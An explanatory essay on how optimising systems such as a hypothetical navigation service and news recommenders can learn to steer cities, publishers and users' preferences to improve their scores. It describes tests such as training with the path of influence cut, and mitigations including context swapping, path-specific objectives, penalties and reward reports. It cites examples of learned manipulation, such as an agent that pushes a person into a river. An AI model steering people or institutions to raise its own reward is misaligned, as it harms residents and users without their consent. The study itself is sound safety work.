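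None of this helps when the effect takes months. Suppose the route service alternates between the diversion on treatment days and the highway on control days, and the city upgrades the local road after 90 treatment days, or 180 days in all. Until then, trips average 22.4 minutes on treatment days and 20.0 on control days. From day 181, the fastest-route rule also uses the upgraded road, so trips average 18.0 minutes on both kinds of day. The switchback shows a loss of 2.4 minutes for six months and no difference after that. It misses the gain from the upgrade because trips become equally fast on treatment and control days.

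Longer periods would not solve the problem, because the city will not narrow the road again when the service switches back. Once the first treatment period has permanently changed a city, comparing periods within that city no longer works. A daily switchback can also miss drivers' slower adjustments. If Google made its change permanent, some commuters might notice that the highway had become quicker and return to it, and part of the 2% would disappear. They could hardly learn this while traffic patterns changed every day.

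### Randomising cities for years

To measure a slow response, the company would have to choose at random which cities get the diversion and keep those assignments for years. The test should also separate each city's reaction from the diversion's immediate effect on travel times. One design is to run the diversion in half of the cities for two years, then use the same fastest-route rule everywhere for a year. In that last year, the two groups have identical software, so any systematic difference in travel times must come from changes in the roads or in the people using them.

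The number of cities depends on how many of them react. Assume that each city has one suitable road, that cities decide independently, and that 10% would upgrade the road within two years without any diversion. An upgrade saves 2.0 minutes per trip, as before. Average travel times also vary between cities with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes for other reasons, but a year of measurements before the start allows researchers to remove part of this variation and reduce it to 0.9. With these assumptions, the number of cities needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level is roughly:

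| Cities that upgrade with the diversion | To detect the extra upgrades | To detect the shorter trips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 74 |
| 30% | 124 | 278 |

For the 74 cities, the calculation is as follows. The diversion raises the share of upgrades by 40 percentage points, so average trips fall by 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.8 minutes. The upgrades themselves also add variation, since some cities gain two minutes and others gain nothing. In a group where a share *p* upgrades, this adds a variance of 4*p*(1 − *p*), and the number of cities in each group is

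$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[(0.81+1.00)+(0.81+0.36)\right]}{0.8^2}\approx 37$$

The trial would take four years: one year to measure the starting point, two with the diversion and one with the same routing everywhere. Without the first year, it would need 144 cities instead of 74. A trial that looked only for upgrades would be cheaper and could finish after two years, but it would show only that routing affects roadworks, not that the effect reaches the feedback signal.

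The experiment would also be hard to justify. People in each treated city lose a total of 2,400 minutes a day until the city upgrades its road. If half of the 37 cities never do so, people in those cities alone would lose about 32 million minutes in two years, or some 62 years. Some residents would have to live with the traffic without having agreed to take part. A company could instead randomise the order in which cities get a change that it already intends to make everywhere. It could then compare cities that have the change with those still waiting, until every city has it. Jerch and colleagues used staggered dates in a similar way to study transit tracking, though nobody had randomised those dates.

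A trial for a news feed could finish in a few months if publishers adapt within two weeks, but it would need dozens of separate markets. France and Quebec would not count as separate because they share publishers, and an American newspaper with readers everywhere could not be assigned to a single group. Regional politics, local news and small languages offer more separate markets than national news does, although the results might not apply to a national newspaper.

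### Measuring the power to steer

Outsiders cannot run such trials, but they can measure something that learned influence requires, which is the ability to change what people do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, defined this ability for any group of people *U* and any set of actions *F* that a company could take. Let *z*(*u*) be what person *u* does now and *z_f*(*u*) what the same person would do if the company took action *f*. The company's *performative power* is

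$$P=\sup_{f\in F}\;\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{dist}\big(z(u),z_f(u)\big)\big]$$

The service's power over a group is the largest average change that any of its available actions could cause in that group. It depends on who is in the group and what counts as a change. For example, the group could be the 1,000 people who cross the local road, and the change could be in their daily waiting time. The diversion adds nothing to that time in the first 90 days and 2.5 minutes per person afterwards. If the period is long enough to include the upgrade, the service's power over them is therefore at least 2.5 minutes, and it could be more because some other routing might affect them more.

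Measuring performative power is useful because, in the researchers' theory, a company with little of it gains little by steering people rather than predicting them. A small local navigation app could therefore optimise a poor objective over a long horizon and still not learn to influence the city's traffic, because it would direct too few drivers to fill a road.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this power for online search in *An Engine Not a Camera*. They developed a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results on volunteers' screens, for example by swapping the first two. The volunteers searched as usual while the extension recorded their clicks. The extension could therefore imitate a change to the search algorithm without the search company's help. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by roughly 40% on average, and by more when ads or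 other elements also pushed it down.

This is direct evidence that ranking can steer a large share of a website's visitors, and it gives a rough estimate of what a website would gain by adapting to the algorithm. But the volunteers were not a random sample of the public. The websites also did not know about the experiment and had no time to react, so it measured how ranking affects users but not how users' clicks affect publishers. It shows that Google could move clicks by this amount, but not that its training rewards doing so.

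A similar extension could reorder the routes a navigation app suggests to volunteers and record which ones they drive. Ideally, the routes would have similar predicted times, so that the experiment does not make people late. This would show how much the order of suggestions affects which route drivers choose, though a few hundred volunteers would be too few to change the traffic on a road.

### Training with the path cut

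Even a successful city trial would not show whether the system had *learned* to cause the city's response. The system might divert traffic onto a local road only because this relieves the highway today, in which case any upgrade to the road would be an accident. To tell whether the influence was learned, engineers can train the system twice, once in a world where the city reacts to its routing and once where it does not. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the same comparison to define exploitation.

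The second world must remove the system's influence on road upgrades but keep the upgrades themselves. If it had no upgrades, its decision rule would never learn that an upgraded road is worth using, and the two rules would differ only because one had adapted to better roads. Engineers can avoid this by copying the upgrade dates from a run in the reactive world into a run in the other one. Both systems then face the same roads, but only in the reactive world do upgrades depend on the system's own choices.

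They should then compare the two rules in a city with the old 26-minute road, where a diversion brings no immediate gain.

| Trained where the city reacts | Trained with the path cut | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| diverts | does not divert | learned influence |
| diverts | diverts | side effect of some other gain |
| does not divert | diverts | learned to avoid the city's reaction |
| does not divert | does not divert | no learned influence found |

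The result in the third row could occur if filling a street led the town to close it, and a system trained in the reactive world therefore learned not to fill it. This would also be learned influence.

A single pair of runs is not enough, because training involves chance. If 14 of 20 systems divert when the city reacts and 2 of 20 do so with the path cut, the difference is very unlikely to be luck. A result in the last row is harder to interpret, because the gain may have been too hard to learn. Like Krueger and colleagues, engineers can begin with a simple test, such as a city that upgrades its road the next day. Once the comparison detects the influence there, they can lengthen the delay until the diversion disappears. If the diversion disappears at ten days, a real delay of two years is reassuring.

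The test must include the outer loop, meaning the process that selects between versions of the system. If the company compares versions across cities and keeps the best one, engineers need to repeat that selection in both worlds.

Engineers can't cut a real city off from its traffic, but they can approximate the test, for example by retraining the system on an edited log in which trips on upgraded roads take as long as they did before the upgrade. If the retrained system suggests fewer small roads than the original in cities where nothing has changed, the original probably learned to favour small roads because upgrades had made trips on them faster. To edit the log, engineers need to know which public decisions the service influenced, so this method only tests for paths of influence that somebody has already thought of.

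Rotating versions between cities, like the context swapping described earlier, does not require such a list. After each move, a different version inherits the results of the previous version's actions in that city. A company could rotate its routing versions every month and check whether a preference for small roads disappears. But rotation did not work in the news recommender that Krueger and colleagues simulated, so a preference that remains could be either an ordinary side effect or an influence that the rotation failed to remove.

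### What to measure before launch

Most of these tests need a record of the world before the system changed it, and nobody can collect that afterwards. The choice of measurements also needs some care. *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021) found that earlier studies of routing mostly looked at things like traffic flow and distance, often on a single corridor or a small network, and that none had examined the effects on several aspects of city life together. A team about to launch a new version should start recording the following, ideally a year ahead for roads and a few months ahead for a feed:

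- Traffic and speeds for all vehicles, from roadside counters as well as users' phones, on roads where the new version will change the number of suggestions and on similar roads where it will not.
- The number of suggestions for each road and hour, the share that drivers follow, and the routes that the old version would have suggested.
- Outcomes for people outside the signal, such as waiting times at crossings, noise and collisions, in the same places.
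- A dated list of complaints, traffic studies, closures and roadworks, with the reasons that officials gave and a note of any data that came from the service.
- For a feed, everything published by a fixed random sample of publishers and creators, including posts that the feed does not show.
- A frozen copy of the old version, with some whole cities or markets that will keep using it, and the date on which they will stop.
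- Every change to the objective, horizon, training data and hand-written rules, along with the comparison that persuaded the company to make it.
- A written forecast of who will react, how, and how soon, with dates for checking it.

Companies already record some of this for other reasons. Keeping the frozen cities on the old version is the hardest part, because their managers will want the new version if it does well.

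## Changing the objective, the training and the oversight

Suppose the tests have found a path by which the route service influences the city. The service sends drivers down the local road when it trains in a world where the city reacts, but not when the engineers cut the path of influence. The engineers can change how far ahead the system looks, which gains it gets credit for, or whose outcomes its signal includes. Regulators and researchers can press the company to disclose those choices. Most of the available methods either remove the incentive to influence the city or protect the people who live there, but not both.

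### Shortening the horizon

The easiest change is to have the objective count fewer days. The diversion lowers the service's total score unless outcomes after day 198 count. A service that counted only the current day would have no reason to accept worse outcomes now for a better road later.

A short horizon also has drawbacks. Gilbert and colleagues' white paper gives the example of a self-driving car that looks only a moment ahead and learns to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign. If the car looks too far ahead, it may learn to crawl to save fuel or prepare for junctions miles away. A route service that ignored the future would also stop learning to avoid streets that a town is likely to close, although residents would welcome that kind of influence.

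An outer loop can undo the effect of shortening a system's training horizon, as population-based training did with learners whose discount factor was zero. If a company trains its routing on one-day outcomes but then chooses between versions by their yearly averages, the effective horizon is a year.

The company therefore also has to shorten its comparisons. It could start each one on launch day and stop before the city can react, but then it wouldn't learn whether drivers still trust the app six months later.

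### Rotating the learners

Context swapping keeps the outer loop but gives the later benefits to a different learner. Krueger and colleagues do this as follows:

1. They create as many copies of the environment as there are learners, for example ten of each.
2. Each learner acts once in its copy and receives its reward.
3. Every learner moves to the next copy in a fixed order, leaving behind any change it has caused.
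4. If there are enough copies, the outer loop compares the learners before any of them returns to a copy it has already visited.

Suppose ten learners play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and only one of them defects. If the defector stayed in its own copy of the game, it would keep facing the effects of its own defection and do worse than the others. When the learners rotate between copies, it always follows a cooperator, so it gains half a point every round, while the learner behind it loses a whole point. The outer loop therefore selects the defector, and defection is the behaviour that the short-sighted training was supposed to produce.

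With rotation, most learners in the two small tests behaved almost as they had without an outer loop. The exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In tests without an outer loop, rotation also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

Rotating networks between copies worked less well for the news recommender. All 20 copies began with the same users, but the recommendations changed each audience differently. The best article for a given type of user then varied between copies, and a network that moved to another copy at every step had to serve them all. Rotation mainly slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and it made no significant difference to how fast or how far the users changed when there was one.

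Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and found that rotation could backfire. Users' interests changed less at first because the recommender was learning slowly. But the varied audiences eventually made its recommendations more accurate, which changed users more. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that learners return to their old copies after a full cycle, so rotation weakens the incentive without removing it.

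Rotation suits the route service better. If versions change cities every month, none stays in one city for the 90 days an upgrade takes. A version that diverts drivers does worse than the fastest-route rule in an ordinary city and no better in one with an upgraded road, so diverting drivers can never give it an advantage. This holds only if the cities' road upgrades are independent. If one state agency pays for all their roads, traffic in one city might bring forward an upgrade in another. Drivers would also have to put up with an app that behaves differently every month.

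### Withholding credit for the city's response

Farquhar and colleagues propose a more direct method for things they call *delicate*, meaning that they are easy to manipulate and that it is hard to say which outcome would be good. A person's political views are an example. Designers can remove the reward the system gets from changing those views, instead of writing a reward for the right ones.

A *path-specific objective* does this by scoring each decision as though the protected part of the world had developed under some default rule. With *r* as the decision rule, *r̄* as the default and *w* as the protected part of the world, the score becomes

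$$\tilde F(r)=F\big(r,\,w(\bar r)\big)$$

This keeps the direct effect of *r* and removes the gain that comes through the world's response.

Their simplest example is an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. Ordinary training teaches it to push. When the person's position is protected, the short path is worth nothing while the person is standing there, so the agent takes the long one. It then has no incentive to push the person, but it will still use the short path if the person falls in by accident.

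Engineers would want the same from the route service, which should use an upgraded road but not fill an old one with traffic to get it upgraded. Here the protected variable is the condition of the local road, and the default is to give everyone the fastest route. The city never upgrades the road under the default, so the score counts 26 minutes for each diverted trip all year.

| First-year average | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
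|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the highway | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 400 trips a day diverted from day 1 | 19.1 | 22.4 |

Each later decision starts from the road's condition at that time. If the city has upgraded the road for its own reasons, the score counts the trip as 15 minutes and the service can send drivers there. The company also has to correct its outer loop. When it compares cities, it could add 11 minutes to every trip on a road that a city upgraded because of the diversion.

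Engineers can work out what the road would have been like by simulating the city under the default rule, using a general rule for how roads change, or assuming that the road stays as it is. Farquhar and colleagues consider simulation the most principled, but it requires a good model of the city. All three methods remove the incentive, provided the assumed road does not depend on the service's choices. A poor assumption makes the routes worse but does not restore the incentive.

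Experiments alone cannot show whether the correction is right when effects unfold over several steps. Traffic on the local road affects both trip times directly and the council's decision. No experiment can make the council see heavy traffic while drivers on the same road experience light traffic, so engineers have to rely on a simulator or further assumptions.

In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty, reasoning that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They applied the correction to the scores that the outer loop used. All three ways of estimating the default reduced the change in interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But interests still changed, as they did even with random recommendations.

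A path-specific objective is therefore safe only if the protected thing is *stable*, meaning that it can withstand influence that nobody aims at it. The city in the example is not stable. If roadworks on the highway made the local road faster for three months, a service that only recommended the fastest route would fill the local road with traffic, the city would upgrade it, and 1,000 people a day would wait longer to cross. The method would also give up beneficial upgrades, such as the one in the earlier version of the example, where each person crossing lost only half a minute. It also protects only what somebody has listed, so if the engineers protect the road but forget its traffic lights, the service can still gain by changing how the lights respond.

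### Penalising the change itself

Carroll and colleagues penalise a recommender for the changes it produces, whether or not it gains from them. They use their learned model of users to ask how much people would have enjoyed the recommended items with different tastes. Training then maximises

$$\hat r(u_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

The first term is the user's enjoyment as judged by their current tastes, the second by their original tastes, and the third by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The weights *ν₁* and *ν₂* set the strength of the penalty, and all three terms had equal weight in the experiments. The table gives the results for simulated users.

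| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long horizon | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender did best with the tastes it had created, and people with their original tastes would have got nothing from it. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call engagement "slightly lower", but few companies would consider a 30% drop slight.

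They also trained recommenders on the learned model instead of on the simulated users, as a real company would probably have to. The penalty still raised the total, from 3.4 to 15.5. But the learned model's estimate for the unpenalised recommender was 7.2, more than twice the true total. The estimates ranked the systems correctly but made the worst one look much less harmful than it was.

A penalty for changing people's preferences can give a system an incentive to preserve them. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this from having no incentive to change preferences, and they often prefer a system with no incentive either way, since people also change their minds because of good arguments. Carroll and colleagues also don't want a recommender that tries to keep its users static, so they don't rely on users' original tastes alone. A route service penalised for any change to the roads might steer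 traffic away from a street to prevent an upgrade that the city needs.

It is also unclear which changes count as natural. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the tastes people would develop if they could see and take in everything available. They use random recommendations instead, because these at least remove the recommender's control. But random recommendations are not neutral, since they changed users in both the news simulation and Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation of political posts. Also, if publishers have already adapted to a feed, a random selection of their stories will reflect that adaptation.

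Farquhar and colleagues would prefer a default rule that designers trust, but people may disagree about which one to trust. For Hall Lane, the natural state could be the traffic before navigation apps existed, the traffic if every app showed the fastest route, or last year's traffic. The choice matters more for a penalty than for a path-specific objective, because under a penalty it determines what counts as harm. If last year's routing had already filled the local road, the upgrade would count as natural under a penalty based on last year's traffic.

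### Counting other people's time

The methods so far leave the people crossing the local road out of the signal. The company could include them by adding their waiting time to its users' travel time, with a weight *λ*. After the upgrade, users gain 2,000 minutes a day and the people crossing lose 2,500, so the diversion is worthwhile in the long run only if

$$2000-2500\,\lambda>0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda<0.8$$

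If the two groups' minutes count equally, training does not favour diverting anyone. Over the first year, a weight of 0.49 is enough to rule out the diversion because users are still recovering their early losses, but a longer horizon requires a heavier weight.

This method addresses harm that the others do not, including side effects that do not benefit users. Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, argued that fleets of self-driving cars should monitor proxies for their wider effects and use those proxies as targets. Google's ten-city experiment slightly raised speeds for people who did not use Maps, which is some practical evidence that routing can help outsiders.

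But a wider objective does not stop the service from influencing the city. If each person crossing loses only half a minute and the weights are equal, the service would recover the early loss by day 234, so it would still have a reason to bring about the upgrade. A private company would in effect be choosing which road the city improves. Gilbert and colleagues object to this kind of "computational governance" in their white paper. They doubt that a company can list everything that matters about a city's roads, and argue that people settle such questions partly through dissent, boycotts and zoning laws.

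The objection is serious, but leaving residents out is also a choice, because it gives them a weight of zero. A city could set the weights itself, or cap the number of cars that an app may send down a street in an hour. A cap is easier to check than a weight and does not require anyone to decide how much a resident's time is worth. Either arrangement could favour residents who are good at lobbying and move traffic to streets where people complain less.

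The system can also distort the new measure by changing who is counted. Suppose the longer wait puts off 300 of the 1,000 people who cross every day. The other 700 lose 1,750 minutes in total, which is less than the 2,000 that users gain. The diversion now looks worthwhile only because it has driven people away. To prevent this, the company would have to keep counting those who no longer cross.

### Writing the choices down

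Some of these choices are political, so people outside the company need to know what they are. In *Reward Reports*, Gilbert and colleagues propose a template with six sections, covering basic details, the aim of the optimisation, affected institutions, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. The template includes a change log, a schedule for revisions and a list of events that trigger an early revision, such as a measurement crossing a safety threshold, whereas other kinds of documentation describe a model or data set at one moment. The white paper names trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups as the intended users, and suggests that people harmed by a system could use the reports in court as "design receipts".

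The white paper's main transport case is a fleet of self-driving cars that grows to cover a city. To make training easier, the designers might have the cars judge a four-way stop only by their distance from other vehicles, ignoring pedestrians' gaze and drivers' hand signals. As the fleet grew, the city would face pressure to rebuild its junctions for the cars' sensors, or pedestrians and cyclists would have to give way. The white paper compares this to the invention of jaywalking, when pedestrians largely gave up control of the street to cars. It quotes Andrew Ng, an AI researcher then on the board of a self-driving company, who suggested working with the government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate".

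Gilbert and colleagues call this regulatory capture. The term usually describes a regulator that serves the industry it is supposed to oversee, often because of lobbying or friendly relations. In their version, nobody has to lobby, because the company's sensors become the main way of seeing the road. A milder version is possible with navigation apps when a city like Campo Grande sets its traffic targets and tracks its progress with Google's estimates.

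An entry for the hypothetical route service might look like this:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim and horizon | Shorten guided trips. Training counts one day, but comparisons between versions last a year. |
| Rewarded | Average travel time of guided trips, including unfinished ones. |
| Measured but not rewarded | Waiting times at crossings, noise, and all traffic on minor roads. |
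| Interests out of scope | People crossing the road, residents and other drivers. |
| Reactions left out | City decisions about roads, closures and signals. |
| Known failure | In simulation, 14 of 20 systems filled the local road when the city reacted, and 2 of 20 when it did not. |
| Recourse | A city can request a cap on any street and will get an answer within ten days. |
| Reasons to reopen | A city begins a traffic study, or the average wait at a crossing rises by a minute. |
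| Change log | March: engineers cut the penalty on minor roads. June: the city upgraded the local road. The following March: managers kept the setting because trips averaged 19.1 minutes. |

The change log is the most useful part because it lists the upgrade between the new setting and the decision to keep it, so a reader can ask whether the setting was kept because of the city's response. The first row also shows that the one-day horizon in training offers little protection.

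Gilbert and colleagues have written reports for systems including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 and a traffic-control project. These reports show that people can fill in the template, but not that doing so changes what a company builds. A company can also leave out reactions it has not thought of or would rather not mention, unless someone else has the power to check.

### What European law requires

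The European Union's Digital Services Act provides some of that power. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated Google Maps as such a platform in April 2023, along with YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and others. Maps counts as an online platform because it publishes material from its users, such as reviews and photographs.

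Article 34 requires these companies to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover risks from the design or functioning of the service, including its algorithms. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable measures to reduce the risks, and these can include changing a recommender. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

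The wording is broad enough to include route suggestions, but the listed risks fit a news feed much better. They include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, civic discourse, public security, public health and children. A feed that pushes political parties towards hostile posts could plausibly affect civic discourse. Noise and fumes from diverted traffic might count as a risk to public health, but an extra 2.5 minutes at a crossing is hard to fit under any of them. Google could comply by concentrating on fake reviews and harmful photographs while saying little about roads.

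Companies published their first risk assessments and audits in late 2024. In 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaigning and research organisations, complained that in their assessments the companies had focused on what users post and given too little attention to risks from the design of their platforms. Learned influence is one such risk, and an assessment limited to harmful content would miss it.

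Enforcement has moved closer to the design of feeds. In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. In January 2026, it extended an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of its recommender. In February, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing features such as endless scrolling and personalised recommendations. These cases focus more on users and researchers than on people who supply content to feeds or live beside roads affected by routing apps, and none involved Google Maps.

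Article 40 may be more useful for studying third parties. Since October 2025, researchers who pass an official vetting process have been able to request internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests, and a platform can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or create security problems. A team could ask Google how many drivers it directed down a particular street each day and how many followed the advice. By combining this data with roadside counts and the dates of council decisions, the team could check the first steps by which a suggestion leads to a public decision. It would first have to persuade the national regulator that traffic on that street is part of a systemic risk.
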